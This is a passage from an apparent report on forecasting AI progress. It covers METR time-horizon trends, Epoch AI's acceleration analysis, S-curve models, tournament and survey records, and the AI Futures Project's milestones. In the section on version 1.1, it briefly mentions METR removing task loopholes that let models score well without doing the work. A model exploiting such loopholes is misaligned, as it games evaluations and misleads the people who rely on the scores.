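| February 2026 | 2.5 hours | 5.6 hours | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| September 2026 | 5.0 hours | 19 hours | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours |
| December 2026 | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last figure is the roughest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

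In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, used the trend to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to that forecast, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours three months before the end of the year.

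METR originally extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027. The AI Futures Project extends the same trend to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive.

### Version 1.1 and a steeper trend

METR revised its test in January 2026. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also dropped or repaired tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

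The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The last column of the table extends each version 1.1 trend for ten months from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models used | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Forecast for September 2026 |
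|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 55 hours |

The long-run figure didn't change, but this is weak evidence that it is robust, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks. The early part of the trend line depends on those three models.

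The choice of period affects the forecast more than the version of the test does. After ten months, the highest of the three forecasts is almost four times the lowest, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours falls between the two faster forecasts.

### The scarcity of long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, its live page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded test nearly saturated.

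Saturation is a problem because METR estimates the horizon by finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. To do that well, it needs many tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 failed few. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 50% point therefore depended on a handful of tasks, most of which had estimated lengths. The top of the horizon's confidence interval, 66 hours, is over 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling.

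Uncertainty about human times affects the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and estimated task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by the same factor of 2.3. This would not change the slope, but it would move a forecast date by 1.2 doublings, which is five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the slope.

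A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult the tasks are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 (60 minutes on the new version), which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The easier range can't explain fast growth in 2026, when the best models were far past 30 minutes.

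### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by checking which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

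Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest and reaches infinity on a finite date. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fell in between. On METR's logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and a line that curves upward means that those intervals get shorter.

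Epoch AI tested the curves by imitating real forecasting. For METR's horizon, it first fitted each curve to the data up to about January 2024 and measured the curve's errors over the following six months. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curve again and measured the new errors, repeating this until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the lowest average error. A curve that fits noise in the past data usually does badly on this test.

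On three of the four measures, the pair of lines did best and a single straight line did clearly worse. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the conditions AI companies train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed an acceleration.

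This is good evidence that a constant seven-month doubling time was out of date by 2026, but it doesn't establish the new rate. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and they diverge quickly beyond the data. Epoch AI also chose the split after seeing how well reasoning models had done, which a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have known. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically.

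The ECI continued to rise quickly after the test. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that pace, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. METR's horizon grew from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the ECI, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to five or six ECI points.

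### Choosing between the long trend and the recent one

A forecaster who uses the long trend gets a more stable slope but has to assume that GPT-2 in 2019 and reasoning models in 2026 improved for similar reasons. Using only the recent trend avoids that assumption, but the slope is much less precise because it is fitted to fewer models over a shorter period. If models arrive at even intervals and scatter equally around the line, the standard error of the slope is proportional to 1/L^1.5, where L is the length of the period. Cutting six years of data to two would then make the standard error about five times larger. The actual loss of precision is smaller because companies released models more often in the later years.

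Doubling times estimated from short periods can be unstable. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days from that year's models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the 2024 figure at about 185 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt estimated 135 days for 2025 and thought progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

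AI companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They could multiply this spending quickly while it was a small share of their computing costs, but not for long once it made up a large share. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth in the time horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. At the time of the post, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. The rate reported in November 2026 was the same, so growth had not yet slowed, though it still could in 2027.

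Another horizon trend gave a similar result. Researchers measured how well models do when they must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at around 30 minutes already.

In these cases, putting more weight on recent data would have helped, but a forecaster could not have known that from the trend line alone. In 2025, the reason to prefer the recent trend was the causal claim that reasoning models were a lasting change in how AI improves. A forecaster who extrapolates from a trend starting in 2024 is assuming that claim.

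### A forecast that growth would level off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* made the opposite claim about the same change. The paper treated reasoning as a new technology that was improving quickly because it was new, and expected the improvement to slow soon. It modelled the horizon as

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R),

where B is the quality of base models, R is the quality of reasoning (set to zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve over time. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026.

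Multiplying the two parts explains how technologies that are each slowing down can together look like exponential growth. While both parts are rising, their growth rates add up, and a new technology can take over as an old one levels off. METR's trend would then continue only as long as new breakthroughs arrived in time.

The paper reported that this model fitted past horizons better than METR's line did, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340. That is weak evidence of a better fit to the whole trend, because the errors are measured in minutes and the most recent models therefore dominate the result. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only 29. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, since METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and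 that its own model was fitted and scored on the same data.

Later AI models have contradicted the forecast. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so if base models were already near their ceiling in June 2026, the combined horizon could at most roughly double after that. The forecast was close to METR's seven-month line, which passes about 4 hours in July 2026, so it should plateau at about 8 hours or less. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was too uncertain to rule this out, but GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is about five times the 8-hour limit.

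The paper also fitted a single S-curve, with an even lower ceiling. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little over 3 hours. The data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A month later, before the paper appeared, METR measured Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same version of the test. METR had warned of this risk. Because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

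The idea behind the forecast could still be right even though the forecast failed. Reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fit suggested, or another technology may have taken over. But if an analyst can add a new S-curve whenever growth continues, the model can fit any outcome. It is useful for forecasting only if someone names the next component, or explains why there won't be one, before the data arrive.

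### How well duration predicts order

Forecasts based on the time horizon rank tasks by how long they take people. This works well on average within METR's own test, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in AI's average success.

Task length is less reliable for predicting which of two particular tasks AI will be able to do first. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two tasks of similar length can therefore become feasible for AI years apart.

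The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how often duration gets a pair in the right order. Suppose that β is 1 and that a model's failures all come from differences between tasks instead of bad luck. If one task takes k times as long as another, the probability that AI manages the shorter one first is

k(k − 1 − ln k) / (k − 1)².

| Ratio of human times | Chance that AI manages the shorter task first |
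|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

The true figures are probably a little higher, because some failures are bad luck. Still, a forecaster needs a roughly tenfold difference to be reasonably confident of the order, even when the tasks all come from a single set and are self-contained and automatically scored.

### Tasks that are easy to verify

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt found a much larger exception for software engineering (SWE) tasks that a computer can check easily and that need few new ideas, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. He estimated that the best public models in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, around 20 times their horizon on METR's test. He had expected it to be only about four times as long.

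He tried using AI on two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With a little guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One of the programs was close to or better than a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The AI made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress on a research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

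The difference comes from how AI handles its mistakes. On an easily checked task, it can write tests and keep changing the program until it passes them. A bad decision then delays the project but doesn't ruin it. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes at random, on average one every 10 hours of human-equivalent work. If every mistake makes the task fail, its 50% horizon is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 hours. If it catches and repairs 95% of its mistakes, one it can't repair comes every 200 hours on average, and the horizon is 139 hours, 20 times longer. At 99%, the horizon is 693 hours. As the repair rate approaches 100%, each further doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in that rate, which is one reason Greenblatt expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially.

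Easy verification also helps during training, as Erdil argued. Greenblatt therefore distinguishes between tasks the AI can check itself, tasks only its trainers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks the biggest gap in performance is between the first group and the second.

This suggests that a two-month software project that AI can easily verify is about as difficult for it as a two-day task from METR's test. Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were two to three times shorter than on METR's test, so a two-day task at a company would be harder than both. The two-month project can come before the two-day company task because it is easier to verify, but duration is still useful for comparing tasks that are equally easy to check. Erdil's factors gave a similar result on the AI Impacts survey.

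The correction is rough, because the figure of 20 comes from one researcher's judgement of a few projects and some demonstrations by others. Greenblatt considered a gap of well over 100 plausible. The correction also applies only to 50% success. He expected horizons on these tasks to reach years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90%.

### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

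METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, changing conditions and the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness delays a milestone without changing the trend. But the comparison covers only two years and includes no task as messy as writing a research paper.

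In November 2026 METR tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model.

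The human times also come from newcomers. On a few jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours. The maintainer's time is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether AI can replace its experienced staff.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. Analysts often estimate a model's METR horizon from its ECI score. Naam finds that, at 80% success, those estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap could come from the difference between newcomers and experienced staff, and some from messiness.

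If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI would reach milestones in real work about five doublings later than on METR's test, or a year and a half later at 3.6 months per doubling. Greenblatt saw little sign in early 2026 that the gap between METR's test and company work was growing quickly. Naam reports that it grew between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon increased much more slowly than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, forecasting when AI will reach milestones in real work will require a separate trend, and the companies have only a few months of data for one.

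## Forecasting tournaments: human judgement against a simple extrapolated line

The accuracy of METR's trend depended on which years a forecaster chose to extend, so a good forecast could reflect the forecaster's judgement as much as the method. Tournaments compare the two more fairly, because many people answer the same questions and the organisers can score a mechanical rule alongside them. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and the median forecast did not clearly beat it either. Most questions covered subjects other than AI, such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. On the AI questions, forecasters expected too little progress, as did those in most later exercises.

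### People against two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with those from two rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

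Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat the no-change rule or the extrapolated trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend.

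Many of the questions suited the rules because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that always answers "no" scores better than a forecaster who gave every event the right probability. Participants also expected climate technology to improve much faster than it did. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

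They made the opposite error on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
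| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The benchmark figures are probably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is a small miss and the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU is a large one.

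These results are also closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because language models improved at all four tasks for largely the same reasons. A forecaster who underestimated general progress would have missed on all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

The Forecasting Research Institute pools all 38 questions when it compares people with the rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trend line also beat people on the AI questions. The no-change rule must have done badly on these four questions, because all four outcomes were large changes. The trend rule is harder to judge, because nobody had a series of olympiad scores to extend, and on MATH a line would have given very different answers depending on the day the forecaster drew it.

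The participants knew about some trends and chose to forecast below them. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of AI spending with Epoch AI's extrapolated trends.

| Source | Yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend | 34% to 91.4% | 4 to 26 times |
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
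| XPT experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.3 to 2.4 times |

Some teams argued that the recent growth could not last many more years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that cheaper computing would offset the growing size of models. These are reasonable causal arguments, and any of them could have been right, but they all point towards slower growth. Forecasters risk this kind of one-sidedness when they list the obstacles to a trend without looking as hard for what might keep it going.

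### Steinhardt's forecasts and the day that changed the line

In August 2021, a year before the XPT, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest for forecasts of the same kind on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They funded a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

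Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest opened, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters also slightly underestimated progress on a video-recognition test, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

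Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which probably explains part of the miss on MMLU. But Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, had no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. It gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years for models to improve. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that the contest's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025.

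The 50.3% came from Google's model Minerva, and Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and Steinhardt would have found that the forecasters had expected too much progress.

Anyone extending a line that summer faced the same problem. The table shows what simple rules would have predicted for MATH a year later.

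| Rule | Forecast for 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|
| No change, set the day before Minerva | About 7% |
| No change, set the day after | 50% |
| Straight line from August 2021 through Minerva | Nearly 100% |
| **Actual best score** | **69.6%** |

All three miss by about 20 points or more. A benchmark less than two years old has too few scores for a reliable trend. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking instead at how scores on other new benchmarks had risen. Scores on Lambada, a language test, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. That history would have justified a much wider range for MATH in 2021.

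Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and did better. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the actual MMLU score at the 66th. He looked at overall trends, but also listed specific ways models might improve, such as larger size and better prompting, and estimated how many points each would add.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had thought the improvements he listed could plausibly add 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of them had happened, at roughly the size he expected. However, he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, and had not considered that the next record-setting model might be fine-tuned on far less mathematical text than Minerva (1.5 billion tokens against 26 billion).

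This is the best documented success in these tournaments for reasoning about causes, and it beat every line in the table. But Steinhardt notes that it covers only two questions. The forecasts also extended only one year ahead, when researchers already knew about most of the improvements he listed. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly junior people who worked on AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so some respondents saw higher starting scores than others.

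| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Here people easily beat the no-change rule. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have been off by 30, even starting from the higher scores after o3. The XPT's finding that individuals could not beat such a rule therefore seems to depend on its questions, whose answers changed slowly.

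Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. A few dozen respondents gave reasons, and Epoch AI thinks two of those reasons explain the error. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and just said the benchmark looked hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest their models were dangerous. A better trend line would not have corrected that assumption about the companies' incentives. Anthropic did publish a score for Claude Opus 4.5, which, according to Planned Obsolescence, solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks the company tried.

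Several respondents predicted software repair scores that were too high. They argued that scores climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve and that companies were training specifically for this benchmark. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly correct and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%.

Extending a trend also failed to predict revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold, so applying the previous year's growth rate to the correct figure would still have produced a forecast that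 was far too low.

On another question, respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, one way to meet OpenAI's definition of "high", and they were probably right. But as with chess, there was another route. A model could also qualify by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known kind of threat, and respondents underestimated that possibility.

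### LEAP's percentile forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which supplied the FrontierMath forecasts, repeats this exercise every month with a more senior group. Its members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. For most quantities, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If they are well calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles, a quarter below and a quarter above.

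FRI can also use the percentiles to separate uncertainty from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues find that 49% of the variation in forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Computer scientists, economists and people in industry gave similar forecasts on average, so the disagreement is mostly within professions.

Most LEAP questions concern outcomes in 2027, 2030 or 2040, so FRI can score few of them yet. Apart from FrontierMath and the panel's Millennium Prize forecasts, the clearest early results concern METR's time horizon at 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest such horizon by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours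 among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' number is what the old METR trend would have given. There are 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of the year. Starting from 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

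while a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. This doesn't prove that the experts extended the slower line, since they could have reached 3.4 in other ways. But by then the faster trend had lasted about two years, and a forecaster who used it would not have seen most of the year's expected growth arrive in under three weeks.

The same experts expected growth to slow sharply afterwards. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, the seven-month trend reaches 8 hours in September 2027 and the four-month trend in February 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2030 would mean a doubling time of almost three years. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trends, and the public said 2037. In earlier LEAP surveys, experts and superforecasters had mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts had tended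 to expect more progress.

### Todd's scores and two errors

In October 2026 Todd compared what had happened with 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own and those of LEAP panelists and AI company leaders. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The table gives three results besides those on mathematics and time horizons. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

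| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of each LEAP group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders said would happen in six months to happen in six to eighteen months. The scenario *AI 2027* was also among the more accurate forecasts, though events have moved more slowly than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate the pace at about 65% of what it predicted, later revised to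 about 75%.

Todd's own five formal forecasts produced three results inside the stated range and two misses, both much too slow. Todd blames two errors.

The first was averaging two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier rate, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. With METR's data, for example, averaging the growth rates of the seven-month and four-month trends gives a horizon of just under 10 hours for September 2026, about half of what the faster trend gives and a quarter of what METR measured.

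Given what Todd knew, it was reasonable to forecast a value between the two trends, since that is the natural median if both are equally plausible. But the range around it should be wide enough to include both trends, because the outcome will probably be near one or the other. Todd adds that even the faster trend needed some allowance for further acceleration.

The second error, which also affected Todd's FrontierMath forecast, was to treat each percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. The resulting inaccuracy grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, which adds 0.71 to its log-odds. A forecaster who adds 2 points every six months expects 16% three years later, while one who follows an S-curve, adding 0.71 to the log-odds every six months, expects 75%.

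Todd reports correcting both errors by the end of 2025 and being more accurate afterwards. That is encouraging for trend extrapolation, but it is one person's account of a few forecasts. The comparison between groups is also informal, because Todd chose which quantities to discuss and the groups did not all answer the same questions. Caution was right on some other questions, such as economic growth and employment, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect by now.

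Cotra used a more transparent method in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, predicting that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 by the end of the year. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly extended the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 with seven weeks left in the year, so the forecast was at least 5 points too low. That is about four months of growth at the old rate, a much smaller miss than most of those Todd describes.

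Cotra had finished third in the AI Digest survey a year earlier, after predicting too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. So experienced forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) says the people with the best records on AI capabilities got them by "taking log-linear graphs seriously", which means extending a steady exponential trend even when the result sounds like science fiction. Nardo thinks their record is much worse on politics and economics, where fewer such graphs exist.

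### What rationales can reveal about method

None of these exercises directly tests dependency models, because nobody told participants which method to use. Steinhardt describes professional forecasters as combining past frequencies, similar cases, trends, expert opinion and guesses about possible surprises. The final number doesn't show how much each contributed. The XPT's trend rule isolates one method, but FRI did not enter a mechanical dependency model alongside it.

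The choice of questions also favours trend extrapolation. Benchmark scores, prices and revenue all have past values to extend, and most of the deadlines that have passed were one to three years after the forecasts. Olympiad gold was the only AI milestone in the XPT results above without a series of past values.

The written rationales are therefore the only evidence of forecasters' methods. By November 2025, LEAP had collected 1.7 million words of rationales, and experts' entries averaged 92 words. Murphy and colleagues use them to describe why some people expect fast progress and others slow. No published study appears to have sorted the rationales by method and compared the groups' accuracy.

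Such a study would be hard to do well. Epoch AI read the 33 rationales that AI Digest's respondents gave for their revenue forecasts to find out only whether they had understood the question. Nine clearly had, two clearly had not, and the other 22 gave rationales too vague to classify. Some said they would "extrapolate previous trends" without saying which ones. People who write rationales may also differ from those who don't, and some may choose a number first and look for reasons afterwards.

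Another weakness of Epoch AI's reading of the Cybench answers is that it started from forecasts already known to be wrong. Some people who judged the benchmark hard without extending its trend forecast too low, but others may have reasoned the same way about software repair, where forecasts below the median turned out to be right. A fair analysis would classify every rationale before anyone knew the outcomes.

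Organisers could get better evidence by randomly assigning some forecasters to extend a measured trend and others to list what must happen first. They could also ask for conditional forecasts, as in FRI's conditional trees. Someone who considers milestone A a hard prerequisite for milestone B must give B no chance of arriving by a date on which A is still missing. If B then arrived before A, that belief would be clearly wrong, whereas an ordinary forecast of B's date can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to A.

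## The AI Futures Project: a trend for the first milestone, dependencies for the rest

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its method in detail, whereas tournament forecasts rarely show which method produced them. The group uses a trend to estimate when AI will take over coding, then a dependency model to estimate how soon each later milestone will follow. In 2025 AI progressed more slowly than the group's scenario *AI 2027* had predicted, and the group moved its dates later. In November 2026 it moved them sharply earlier, after METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic far more than the group's model had predicted. None of the milestones is known to have been reached, so the record is better evidence about the trend than about the dependencies.

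### Four milestones and a feedback loop

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the new model, which forecasts four milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
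| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
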